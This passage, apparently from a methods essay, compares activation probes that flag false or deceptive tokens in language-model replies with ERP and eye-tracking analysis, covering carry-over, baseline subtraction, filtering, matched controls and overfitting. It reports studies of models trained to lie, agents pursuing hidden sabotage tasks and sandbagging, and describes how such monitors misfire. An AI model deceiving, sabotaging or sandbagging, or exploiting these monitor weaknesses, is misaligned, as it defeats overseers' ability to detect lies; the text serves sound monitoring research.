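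Other evidence shows that activations change at sentence boundaries more generally. In *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) ran Qwen3-4B on the Natural Stories texts. Activations varied in more independent directions at the last word of a sentence than elsewhere, and the largest change from one word to the next came just after the boundary. Human reading times for the same texts also peaked at the last word and then dropped. The study covered only one model and trained no probes, so it doesn't show that the last word holds a summary. It does give a reason to expect that weights learned mid-sentence will work less well at the end of a sentence.

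In Orgad and colleagues' study, reading the token after the answer worked about as well as reading the answer itself. That token is often a punctuation mark, so the tendency of information to gather at punctuation may help explain the result. But any token right after the answer is well placed to copy information from it, whether or not it is punctuation.

### How carry-over misleads a monitor

Suppose a probe's score rises by 4 at a false word, by 2 at the next token and by 1 at the token after that. If two errors are close together, their effects add up. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model replies, "It is Sydney, Victoria, on the coast." Sydney is on the coast, but it isn't the capital, and it is in New South Wales, not Victoria. Without noise, the scores are:

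| | It | is | Sydney | , | Victoria | , | on | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False word? | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A monitor with a threshold of 1.5 flags four tokens in a row, from "Sydney" to the second comma, so the alarms alone don't show that there are two errors. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor also flags "on", the first word of a true claim. In a longer reply, the monitor could flag a whole true sentence this way. If the model stores information about an error at a full stop and uses it while processing the next sentence, the true sentence "Canberra is inland" could get a high score because of the lie before it.

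Carry-over also complicates training. If a developer labels only "Sydney" and "Victoria" as false, the first comma becomes a negative example even though its activations partly resemble those of a false token. The probe can lower its score at the comma by giving less weight to the features the comma shares with "Sydney", but it may then detect "Sydney" less well.

A method that uses the scores themselves to find the informative tokens can make the opposite mistake. If the score peaks one token late, as reading times did in the Brown data, it will label the comma. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad partly guard against this by accepting only tokens from the part of the statement that completes the claim. Obeso and colleagues' second penalty lets any token within a false name carry the high score, but it doesn't help if the peak comes after the name.

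Carry-over doesn't always prevent precise detection. The token-labelled probe in *Try training token-level probes* mostly avoided it, at least in short answers.

### Averaging scores by distance

The simplest way to measure carry-over is to line up many replies at the false word and average the scores across replies at that word, one token later, two tokens later and so on. This is the same logic as an event-related potential (ERP).

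Nearby errors distort these averages. In the reply above, the scores from "Sydney" onwards are 4, 2, 5 and 2, and those from "Victoria" onwards are 5, 2, 1 and 0. Their averages are 4.5, 2, 3 and 1, although a single error adds only 4, 2, 1 and 0. The false peak two tokens after an error appears because "Victoria" comes two tokens after "Sydney". Averaging only over replies with one error avoids the problem.

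Pairs of prepared replies can isolate the effect of an earlier word. Only the city name differs between "Sydney, a lovely place to visit" and "Canberra, a lovely place to visit", so any difference between the scores at "lovely" must come from that name. To check that the probe isn't just reacting to the name, the researcher can also ask for Australia's largest city, which makes "Sydney" correct and "Canberra" wrong.

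Researchers have made related measurements on probes. Orgad and colleagues aligned replies on the answer, and Raghav tracked how well a probe predicted a leak one or more steps ahead. But Orgad and colleagues trained a new probe for each position, so their results show where a probe can find the information, not how long one probe's score stays high after an error.

### Regression with earlier words

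Regression can separate errors that occur close together. Let *F*(*t*) be 1 if token *t* is false and 0 otherwise. The lagged regression, which is the method behind the reading-time results, is then

score(*t*) = *b* + *c*₀ · *F*(*t*) + *c*₁ · *F*(*t* − 1) + *c*₂ · *F*(*t* − 2) + noise

The example has no noise, so we can solve it by hand:

1. "It" has a score of 0 and no false word at or before it, so *b* = 0.
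2. "Sydney" is false and follows no other false word, so *c*₀ = 4.
3. The first comma comes one token after a false word, so *c*₁ = 2.
4. "Victoria" is false and comes two tokens after another false word, so *c*₀ + *c*₂ = 5 and *c*₂ = 1.

This recovers the 4, 2 and 1 that the simple averages had distorted. Real scores are noisy, so the researcher would fit the equation to many replies. Kuribayashi and colleagues also control for the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it. A regression on probe scores would need similar controls for rare tokens and punctuation.

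The regression can miss carry-over that lasts longer than its window. Smith and Levy chose windows of two words for eye-tracking and four for self-paced reading after looking at the data, then checked that longer windows gave the same results. With a language model, even a long window could miss information that reappears at a distant full stop. Adding a separate term for full stops that end a sentence containing a false word would capture this effect. The distance between the false word and the full stop would have to vary across sentences, because otherwise the regression couldn't separate an effect of the punctuation from ordinary carry-over at that distance.

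A monitor could use the fitted values to correct its scores as the model writes. Here, each error adds half as much at the next token and a quarter as much at the one after, so the correction is

corrected(*t*) = score(*t*) − 0.5 · corrected(*t* − 1) − 0.25 · corrected(*t* − 2)

The corrected scores are 0, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which separate the two errors. The correction makes the noise about 13% larger if the noise is independent from token to token. The method also assumes that carry-over always has the same shape, which may not hold because a model's attention weights depend on the text.

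ERP researchers face the same overlap when the brain is still responding to one word as the next appears. In 2015, Smith and Kutas described a regression method that treats the continuous recording as a sum of overlapping responses and estimates them all together. It works only if the time between events varies enough to separate the responses. Because tokens come in discrete steps, a probe can use the lagged regression above as the equivalent, with a separate set of terms for each kind of event, such as false words, full stops and the starts of sentences.

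None of the probe studies discussed so far fits a lagged regression or corrects for overlap in this way, so both are proposals here.

### Training at one position and testing at another

A low score at a later token can mean that the signal is gone or that the model now stores it in a different form. In 2014, King and Dehaene described a way to tell these apart in brain recordings. They train a classifier at each moment and test it at every other moment. The brain is keeping the same pattern of activity if a classifier works across a long stretch, and the pattern is changing if each classifier works only near the moment it was trained on.

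For a language model, the moments become token positions. Take replies with one false word, "Sydney", and suppose that activations have just two numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Compared with true replies, the average activation in false replies differs by (2, 0) at the answer, (1, 0) at the comma after it and (0, 2) at the full stop. Difference-of-means probes then get these AUROCs:

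| Trained at | Tested at the answer | Tested at the comma | Tested at the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Comma | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The comma holds a weaker copy of the answer's signal, so a probe trained at the answer tends to give high scores to commas after false answers. The full stop holds just as much information as the answer, but in a different direction. A researcher using only the answer probe would wrongly conclude that the signal had disappeared by the end of the sentence.

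Researchers have tested parts of this grid with probes. Orgad and colleagues' results for separate positions cover its diagonal, where each probe reads the kind of token it was trained on. Sadeghi and Becker applied last-token weights to every token and took the maximum score, so the resulting drop in performance gives only a rough idea of one row. The weights may point in the wrong direction at other positions, scores there may be higher on average for true and false replies alike, or both may contribute to the drop. Each cell of the full grid compares scores at a single position, so a shift in the average can't affect it.

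The grid doesn't show how the signal reached the later token. Researchers can test this by blocking attention to "Sydney" from later tokens and running the text again. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they blocked attention to the key words of the question. If the score at the full stop falls when only the full stop's attention to "Sydney" is blocked, the information came directly from "Sydney". If the score falls only when attention to "Sydney" from the comma and the other words in between is also blocked, the information passed through them.

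## What should a reading be compared with?

A score of 3 at "Sydney" says little until we know what score to expect there if nothing is wrong. Researchers call the thing they compare with a baseline, but they use the word for three different things:

| Baseline | Example for the Sydney reply | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier interval in the same recording or text | The score at the end of the prompt | Did the score change when the model gave its answer? |
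| A matched control text | The score at "Sydney" when the question asks for Australia's largest city | Did the falsehood raise the score, or just the word? |
| A rival detector that sees only the text | A classifier trained on the words of the same replies | Do the activations add anything to the words? |

A monitor can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. For example, its score might jump at "Sydney" only because the probe responds to place names. If so, the score would jump just as much when "Sydney" is the right answer.

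### Subtracting the voltage before a word

ERP researchers routinely use the first kind of baseline. The voltage on the scalp drifts slowly, mainly because of the skin, so it can be well above zero when one word appears and well below zero when another does. Researchers average the voltage over the baseline interval, often the 100 or 200 milliseconds before the critical word, and subtract the result from the whole stretch:

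corrected(*t*) = voltage(*t*) − average voltage in the baseline interval

This is safe if the conditions being compared don't differ systematically in that interval. If they do, subtraction moves the earlier difference into the response to the critical word.

In LibreTexts' *Exercise*, the ERP methodologist Steven Luck gives the example of a stimulus that appears every 700 milliseconds and produces a slow positive wave that hasn't ended when the next stimulus arrives. The leftover voltage raises the next baseline, so subtracting that baseline pushes the next response down. This does little harm if the leftover voltage is the same in every condition. But rare stimuli produce a larger wave than frequent ones, so a response that follows a rare stimulus could look too small.

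Luck checked for this by taking the baseline from before the previous stimulus. The difference between conditions remained, so overlap hadn't created it. But the voltage had more time to drift from this earlier baseline, which made the measurements noisier.

In language experiments, the word before the critical word can cause the same problem. A well-known theory holds that readers identify a word's grammatical category before its meaning. Much of the evidence was an early negative wave, about 150 milliseconds after a word of the wrong category. Steinhauer and Drury criticised these experiments in a 2012 review, which Fromont, Steinhauer and Royle (2020), in *Verbing nouns and nouning verbs*, summarise. Many of the experiments compared German sentences like these:

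- "Die Bluse wurde **oft** gebügelt" ("The blouse was often ironed")
- "Die Bluse wurde **am** gebügelt" ("The blouse was on-the ironed")

The two sentences share the critical word but differ in the word before it. "Oft" has a meaning of its own and "am" is a function word, so they produce different N400s, and the difference can fall in the baseline interval. Suppose the voltage in that interval is −2 microvolts after "oft" and 0 after "am", and the voltage at the critical word is −1 in both sentences. Subtracting the baseline gives +1 for the correct sentence and −1 for the faulty one, so the faulty sentence appears to produce a negative wave that starts immediately and lasts.

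Some researchers moved the baseline to the first 100 milliseconds after the critical word appeared. According to Fromont and colleagues, this doesn't rule out the artefact. It also makes an effect likely to appear at 100 milliseconds, because the correction forces the conditions to match until then.

The review also found that "gebügelt" can be an adjective, as in "on the ironed shirt", so the second sentence isn't yet ungrammatical at the word where researchers measured the response to the error. Fewer than half of the studies in the review found the early wave.

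Fromont and colleagues then ran an experiment in French that used both nouns and verbs as critical words and matched the words just before them. In 36 readers, category errors produced an N400 and then a later positive wave, but no distinct response in the first 300 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the early response isn't a general reaction to category errors, though one French experiment can't show that every German result was an artefact. Steinhauer (2010) had made a related objection to studies of "ever", which is fine in "John hasn't ever been to Paris" but not in "John has ever been to Paris". The designs of those studies couldn't separate the effect of the error from the effects of the words and the context.

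### The same subtraction with probe scores

Suppose a monitor subtracts the score at the token before the answer from the score at the answer. The probe in this example gives high scores to hedging words like "think". The car seller gives the last two replies, one in a conversation where the brakes are worn and the other in a conversation where they are new.

| Reply | Honest? | Score before the answer | Score at the answer | After subtraction |
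|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think Canberra" | Yes | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "It is Canberra" | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "The brakes are fine" (worn) | No | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "The brakes are fine" (new) | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two replies about Canberra have the same score at the answer, but subtraction makes the second look more suspicious. The difference comes entirely from "think" and "is".

In the brakes example, subtracting the score at "are" from the score at "fine" hides a real difference. The lie scores 3 higher than the honest reply at "fine". But the system prompt included the fact that the brakes were worn, and the lie's score was already 3 higher at "are", so the two replies score the same after subtraction.

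### How much to subtract

Alday (2019), in *How much baseline correction do we need in ERP research?*, proposes estimating from the data how much to subtract. The baseline becomes a predictor in a regression:

*y*(window) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · condition + *β*₂ · baseline + noise

Here *y* is the average voltage in the time window of interest on a single trial, and *β*₁ is the effect the researcher wants to estimate. If *β*₂ is 1, this is ordinary subtraction. If *β*₂ is 0, there is no correction. An extra term can let the weight differ between conditions.

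Alday argues that ordinary subtraction defeats its own purpose. If the conditions don't differ in the baseline interval, as the method assumes, then the baseline values are just noise, and subtracting them adds their variance to the measurement. But this argument treats the noise before the word as independent of the noise after it, whereas slow drift affects both. If the two have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the noise changes as follows:

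| Correlation *ρ* | No correction | Full subtraction, √(2 − 2*ρ*) | Regression, √(1 − *ρ*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Subtraction reduces noise only when the correlation is above 0.5. Given enough data to estimate the weight, regression never does worse than either alternative. When drift dominates, regression is almost the same as subtraction.

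Alday reanalysed an N400 experiment in which 20 people in virtual reality heard words that did or didn't match what they saw. The estimated weight was about −0.2, so full subtraction moved the data in the wrong direction. The main N400 effect appeared with every method. The original researchers had also reported a later effect, from 600 to 800 milliseconds. That effect nearly vanished with regression or no correction, which suggests that subtraction had carried a small, chance difference forward from the baseline interval.

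Others defend routine baseline correction. Luck considers it essential in 99.9% of experiments because the slow noise is so large. Tanner, Norton and colleagues also recommended keeping it in their 2016 paper *On high-pass filter artifacts (they’re real) and baseline correction*, a reply to Maess, Schröger and Widmann, who wanted to replace it with filters that remove slow changes.

The disagreement is partly about how much drift is left in the data. Alday reanalysed recordings that had already been filtered to remove drift, both during the experiment and afterwards, and expects unfiltered recordings to need more correction. The weight of −0.2 therefore shows that the right amount of correction isn't always 1, but not that it is usually close to 0.

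Regression also doesn't fully solve the problem when conditions differ before the critical word. Suppose the fitted weight for the probe scores above is 0.5. The false difference between the two Canberra replies shrinks from 2 to 1. The real difference between the two replies about brakes is now 1.5 instead of 0, but it should be 3. A regression can estimate how strongly two scores are related, but it can't show whether the earlier score is a nuisance or an early sign of the lie.

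### Filters that create effects before their cause

Filters can also remove unwanted changes from a recording. A high-pass filter weakens slow changes and a low-pass filter weakens fast ones. The cutoff is in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, so a high-pass filter at 0.3 Hz weakens anything that takes longer than about three seconds to repeat.

*How inappropriate high-pass filters can produce artifactual effects and incorrect conclusions* (Tanner, Morgan-Short and Luck, 2015) showed that these filters can create false effects in EEG recordings. Its 24 participants read sentences with errors of grammar ("Many doctors claims that…") or of meaning ("The rough part of the wood was swallowed to perfection"). Without a high-pass filter, the errors of grammar produced a positive wave called the P600, which began about 500 milliseconds after the word, and the errors of meaning produced a negative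 wave called the N400.

The results were similar with cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. At 0.3 Hz and above, sentences with grammatical errors produced a false but statistically significant N400 before the P600. At 0.7 Hz and above, errors of meaning also produced a false positive-going wave before the true N400. The strongest filters removed the real P600 effect and left only the false N400. Many researchers take the N400 as a sign of difficulty with meaning and the P600 as a sign of difficulty with grammar, so from that result they would have wrongly concluded that readers had difficulty with meaning rather than grammar.

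Tanner and colleagues give two reasons to think the filter did not reveal a real N400 that drift had hidden. The same filters created a negative wave from an artificial signal that contained only a positive one. The false N400 also appeared in the 16 participants who mainly showed a P600 and had no sign of an N400 in their unfiltered data.

An effect can appear before its cause because researchers usually run these filters over the recording in both directions, so each filtered value depends on both earlier and later data. A low-pass filter spreads a wave out on both sides. A high-pass filter subtracts that spread-out wave from the original, which leaves dips on either side of a positive wave.

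Mild filtering is still useful. In simulated experiments based on these data, the real P600 was most likely to be detected with a 0.1 Hz filter, which did better than no filter. LibreTexts' *Key Takeaways and References* recommends keeping frequencies from 0.1 to 30 Hz in most experiments and testing any heavier filter on artificial waves first.

### Smoothing token scores

The same thing happens when researchers smooth a probe's scores. Suppose the score is 6 at "Sydney" and 0 everywhere else. A centred average uses each token and its two neighbours, while a trailing average uses each token and the two before it.

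| | The | capital | is | Sydney | , | a | lovely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Centred average | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Trailing average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raw score minus centred average | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the centred average places the start of the lie at "is". A researcher could take this as evidence that the model planned the lie before stating it, although the probe detected nothing until "Sydney". The trailing average can't raise the score early, but it can make a lie appear to start late. If the score rises to 6 and stays there, the trailing average goes 2, 4, 6 and crosses a threshold of 3 one token after the lie begins.

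Subtracting a running average from the scores works like a high-pass filter. It can remove slow changes caused by topic, but it also lowers the scores just before a lie, which can make the model look unusually honest there. If a reply is deceptive from start to finish and every token scores 6, the subtraction reduces the scores in the middle of the reply to 0. Subtracting the average of the whole reply would reduce every score to 0.

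The analogy with brain recordings is imperfect. A monitor that runs while the model writes can't use later tokens, so centred smoothing is a risk mainly for researchers who analyse finished replies. Activations also have no electrical drift, so there is less reason to filter them. And because a model can't read ahead, if the raw score rises at "is", the rise is real, although it may reflect the choice of the next word rather than a plan to deceive.

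Anyone who finds an early effect in smoothed scores can therefore check the raw ones. *Implicit learning of predictable sound sequences modulates human brain responses* reports an equivalent check on brain recordings. It repeats the analysis on data without a two-way low-pass filter, because the filter may have created some of the early effects.

### Subtracting the score at the end of the prompt

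For a monitor, the end of the prompt looks like the natural baseline interval, because the model hasn't written anything yet. Suppose the score at the answer is the sum of three parts: *c* from the topic and style of the conversation, *i* from an intention to deceive that was already present, and *e* from the false word itself. If the first two are the same at the end of the prompt, then

(*c* + *i* + *e*) − (*c* + *i*) = *e*

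Subtraction is useful for studying honest errors that arise while the model writes, because there is no *i* and subtraction removes differences between conversations. It also makes sense for content-defined lies if the question is whether the false word adds anything to what the prompt already showed.

Subtraction is the wrong correction for context-defined lies. "The brakes are fine" has the same words whether or not it is a lie, so *e* may be the same in both cases, and subtraction then removes the only difference, *i*. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how much can already be present at the end of the prompt. In its main experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Training with rewards taught Gemma-2-9B to answer allies truthfully and always lie to rivals.

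One probe read the last prompt token in the final layer, just before the model gave its one-letter answer. It had learned to predict the secret value from conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, so it ranked almost every pair in reverse. Since the model's answers to rivals were always the opposite of the truth, the same scores predicted the coming answer with an AUROC of 0.994. A monitor that subtracted this reading could remove most of what identifies the false answer. However, the game is very simple, and a longer reply may be less fully determined before the model starts writing.

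Even for errors, subtracting the prompt score can make a working monitor worse, because it discards information about how hard the question is. A designer who only wants to catch as many errors as possible should give the monitor both scores and let training set the weights. When several replies have the same prompt, subtraction doesn't change their ranking.

Subtraction also requires the probe to work at both positions, even though a template marker at the end of the prompt is a very different token from "Sydney". The effect of the topic must also carry over in full. If only half of it reaches the answer, subtracting all of it reverses the bias instead of removing it.

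### Matched texts

A matched control text avoids these problems by comparing two readings at the same position. Take two questions that differ in one word, each with two possible answers. Suppose the probe adds 1 for the word "Sydney", 0.5 when the question asks for the capital, and 2 when the answer is false:

| Question | "It is Sydney" | "It is Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| "Which city is Australia's capital?" | 3.5 (false) | 0.5 (true) |
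| "Which city is Australia's largest?" | 1 (true) | 2 (false) |

If we compare only the two answers about the capital, the false one scores 3 points higher, but 1 of those points comes from the city's name. Across all four texts, each question gets one true answer and one false one, and each city is used once as a true answer and once as a false one. The false answers average 2.75 and the true ones 0.75, which gives the correct difference of 2.

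The set also controls for position and length, provided the tokenizer splits both alternatives in each pair into the same number of tokens. Length matters because a maximum and an average over tokens can both change with how many there are, even when no token carries evidence.

Researchers who want to study what a model says on its own can't write the replies in advance, but they can match the prompts. For their test with misleading hints, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered the same way all ten times without a hint. They then sampled each hinted prompt up to 16 times, until they had both an honest and a deceptive answer. Both answers come from the same hinted prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting the hint.

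They also matched agents that had a hidden side task with agents that didn't. The positive examples are an agent's steps from the first one that pursued the side task onward. The negative examples include the same agent's earlier steps, so a probe that detected only the secret instruction would flag those too and score badly. They also include every step from agents without a side task, so a probe can't succeed just by giving later steps higher scores. But this setup tests for harmful actions, so a probe that detects a real intention to sabotage before the agent acts on it is marked as a false positive.

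Matched groups always still differ in whatever defines them. ERP Info's *Steve’s Tips for Reading and Evaluating ERP Studies* advises researchers to "use identical stimuli across conditions and vary only the task instructions". For a deception probe, this means keeping the words, positions and length of the reply the same while the instruction changes. Cooney and colleagues asked the same trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Varying the wording makes it harder for a probe to rely on a single phrase, but the probe could still respond to the instruction to lie.

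The two readings must also come from the same probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also tested how well probes recovered the secret value under 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. When a new probe was fitted for each wording, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, but a single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. Much of the variation therefore came from refitting the probe, so the low scores are weak evidence that some instructions changed how the model represented the truth.

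### What the words alone reveal

A probe can pass many tests by using information that is plain in the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that read the last prompt token to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

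Similar accuracy doesn't prove that two detectors rely on the same cues, so Wang and colleagues also made harmless versions of the harmful requests, with the same structure and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points on these versions. With Llama-3.1-8B and one pair of datasets, a probe that had been 99.5% accurate classified only 20.6% of the harmless versions correctly. When GPT-4o reworded them, accuracy rose to 96%. The probe had apparently learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased. Single words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

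A text-only detector would have revealed part of this problem with little effort. A fair control should train on the same examples as the probe and read all the text that can affect the activations. In the game with allies and rivals, a detector that reads only the answer can't identify the lies, but one that reads the whole prompt can identify all of them by looking for the word "rival". A designer who tested only the answer-only detector would overestimate how much the probe had learned about lying.

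The model's written reasoning is also a useful comparison. When a language model read the reasoning of Cooney and colleagues' models, which were trained to lie, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the probes. Its score was high partly because the researchers had used the reasoning to verify that each model held the belief it denied.

A monitor should also be compared with text-only detectors, since it is worth building only if it is more accurate or cheaper than the alternatives. Boxo and colleagues compared their probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to rate how deceptive each argument was. A prompted model is a useful comparison, but it hasn't been trained on the dataset, so it may miss shortcuts in the wording that a probe could learn.

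Hollinsworth and colleagues tested stronger competitors on agents. In the 14 sabotage scenarios, the best monitor that read the agents' actions had an AUROC of 97.7%, one percentage point below the best probe. On a second set of tasks, the best such monitor scored 97.6% and the best probe scored 98.0%. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on their largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. But the text monitors weren't given the system prompt or the agent's reasoning, while the activations could contain information from the system prompt. Some of the probe's advantage may come from access to more text, and testing a monitor that also read the system prompt would show how much.

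## How can one choose positions without fitting them to the test data?

A designer who tries many monitors and reports the best one can get a misleading result, even after comparing it with all the right baselines. Five read windows, four pooling rules and 32 layers make 640 combinations, and some of them will do well on any test set by luck.

We can estimate the effect of luck by looking at probes that only guess. With *n* false and *n* correct replies in the test set, the AUROC of such a probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

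√( (2*n* + 1) / (12*n*²) )

With 50 replies of each kind, this is 0.058. If the probes' scores are independent, the best of them should have about this AUROC:

| Guessing probes tried | 50 false and 50 correct replies | 500 false and 500 correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 640 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The table's figures are for independent combinations. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so 640 real combinations offer fewer chances of a high score by luck. But luck can also raise the scores of probes that work. If 20 independent probes all have a true AUROC of 0.85, the best of them will typically score above 0.9 on the smaller test set, then fall back to 0.85 on new replies. Training the probes on separate data doesn't prevent this, because choosing a position by its test score also fits the monitor to the test data.

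### Choosing a time window after seeing the brain waves

ERP researchers face the same temptation, since they record voltages at hundreds of moments and at many electrodes. In *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*, Luck and Gaspelin (2017) demonstrated the danger with a trick. They described an experiment in which 12 people watched a stream of letters and digits, where some characters repeated the one before. The question was whether the brain notices repetitions that don't matter for the task.

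Luck and Gaspelin looked at the average waves, saw two places where repetitions and non-repetitions seemed to differ, and tested those. Repetitions produced a larger wave over the right side of the head between 50 and 150 milliseconds (*p* = 0.031), and over the centre and back of the head between 150 and 250 milliseconds (*p* = 0.026). Both differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires *p*, the chance of a difference at least that large when there is no real effect, to be below 0.05. The data therefore seemed to show that the brain detects repetitions within about 100 milliseconds.

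Luck and Gaspelin then revealed that the "repetitions" were a random 128 of each person's 640 trials, so both effects were noise. Scanning the waves for differences amounts to hundreds of comparisons by eye, even if the researcher then runs only a few formal tests. When Luck and Gaspelin instead tested every moment at every electrode and corrected for the number of tests, no difference remained significant.

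Fixing the window in advance doesn't help if the researcher still runs many tests. With *c* independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95ᶜ

When there are no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 14% for three tests, 30% for seven and 51% for 14, the number in the repetition analysis. Luck and Gaspelin simulated 10,000 experiments with 15 tests each and no real effects, and 53.3% gave at least one significant result.

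Luck and Gaspelin prefer to choose time windows and electrodes before seeing the data. If earlier research gives no guidance, a researcher can find the window with a separate, simpler comparison. For example, comparing faces with other objects shows when the brain responds to faces, and that window can then be used to compare male and female faces. Another option is to average the conditions together, find where the combined wave is largest, and compare the conditions there. Luck and Gaspelin consider replication the most important safeguard, but 12 of the 14 ERP papers they checked from early 2015 reported only one experiment.

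A monitor's designer can use simple true and false statements to choose a position, then read that position to detect harder errors. This works only if the signal appears in the same place in both. The designer can also narrow the choice without looking at any probe's score by lining up pairs of texts to see where they start to differ.

### Overlapping measures still add false positives

Trying several positions on the test data risks fitting the choice to that data, even though positions in the same reply often give similar scores. Many eye-tracking researchers assumed that trying several measures of reading time did little harm because the measures overlap heavily. For example, the time before the eye leaves a word includes the first fixation on it.

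In *False positives and other statistical errors in standard analyses of eye movements*, von der Malsburg and Angele (2017) simulated 100,000 reading experiments and tested four common measures at one word. When there was no real effect, 14.8% of the experiments still gave at least one significant result. Four independent measures would have given 18.5%, so the overlap between the measures lowered the rate only a little. Testing a second word or phrase raises the rate to 27.4%, and testing a third raises it to 38.2%, assuming that the results at different words are independent.

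The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With four measures, this lowered the rate of false positives to 4.2%. It also lowered the chance of detecting real effects by less than 20 percentage points, but increasing the numbers of readers and sentences from about 25 to 45 more than offset that loss. Sadeghi and Becker's small gains on sentiment from averaging were also not significant, because of a correction for multiple tests.

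Von der Malsburg and Angele also found that some measures are much noisier than others. A real slowdown of 20 milliseconds almost always showed up in the first fixation, but only about half the time in a measure that includes looking back at earlier words. An effect can therefore appear in one measure but not another because the second is noisier. Similarly, a probe might find a signal at the answer but miss one at the end of the reply because activations at the end vary more for unrelated reasons.

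### Why a cluster test doesn't show where a signal starts

With hundreds of time points, the Bonferroni correction is usually too strict to be useful. Many brain researchers instead use cluster-based permutation tests, which take advantage of the fact that real effects tend to last for several neighbouring moments. As Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, explains, they work as follows:

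1. Compare the two conditions at every moment and mark the moments where the test statistic passes a threshold.
2. Join neighbouring marked moments into clusters and add up the statistics in each.
3. Shuffle the condition labels, repeat the first two steps, and record the largest sum. Do this thousands of times.
4. Call a cluster in the real data significant if its sum is larger than 95% of the sums recorded from the shuffled data.

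The same steps would work on probe scores from replies aligned at the answer. But a significant result shows only that the conditions differ somewhere. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) warn in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect* that such a result doesn't support claims about when an effect starts or ends. The documentation for FieldTrip, a toolbox for analysing brain recordings, gives the analogy in *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* that showing men's and women's bodies differ in their dimensions doesn't show that their feet differ in size.

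Researchers often make such claims anyway. Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris, in *Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests*, surveyed 58 studies that used an older method, which counts how many statistically significant time points occur in a row. In 32% of those studies, the researchers inferred exactly when an effect began or ended. Neither the older method nor cluster tests control how often such a claim is wrong.

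In Rousselet's simulations, the effect started at 160 milliseconds. With 50 trials per condition, the first significant moment in a cluster test was typically 34 milliseconds late. With 150 trials, it was still 18 milliseconds late. A common alternative, which limits the share of false positives among significant results, was typically 22 milliseconds late but placed the start too early in 32% of simulations.

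The apparent start of an effect depends on the amount of data, as FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?* explains with the formula

*t* = √*N* · difference / standard deviation

where *N* is the number of trials. More data doesn't systematically change the difference or the standard deviation, but it does increase *t*. Suppose a probe's scores for false and correct replies differ by 0.1 standard deviations two tokens before the answer, 0.3 just before it and 1 at the answer. The early differences could arise because the false replies tend to answer harder questions. With a threshold of *t* = 2, the results are:

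| Number of replies | *t* two tokens before | *t* just before | *t* at the answer | Apparent start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | The answer |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Just before the answer |
| 900 | 3 | 9 | 30 | Two tokens before the answer |

A researcher with 900 replies might place the point at which the model "knew" about the error earlier than a researcher with 25 replies would, even though the model is the same. Matched replies give a firmer limit on how early that point can be, because no difference between them can start before their wording diverges.

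The designer of a monitor often doesn't need to determine when a signal starts. Under FieldTrip's guidance, a researcher who chooses a time window in advance can claim that the conditions differ within that window. A designer can likewise decide in advance to read the last token of the answer and test whether a probe works there.

### An experiment with a frozen read window

One forum post describes an experiment on deception probes that followed this principle. In earlier work, its author had trained probes on role-playing replies and tested them on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). On all five models, the probes mostly ranked the replies backwards, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. The role-playing replies were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies were multiple-choice answers with formatting tags. The author suspected that averaging over the whole response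 made the probes too sensitive to this difference in format.

To test this, the author rewrote each sandbagging reply as "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the chosen answer. Exploratory tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. The author applied a selection rule to the Llama results to choose the alternative to averaging over the full response, which was to use the final four response tokens. The author then froze the design and the main measure, which was the difference in the template's effect on AUROC between the two pooling rules.

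The final test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had played no part in choosing the window. For each pooling rule, the author trained a separate probe on 287 role-playing replies, then applied it to both versions of 912 sandbagging and honest replies:

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Final four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

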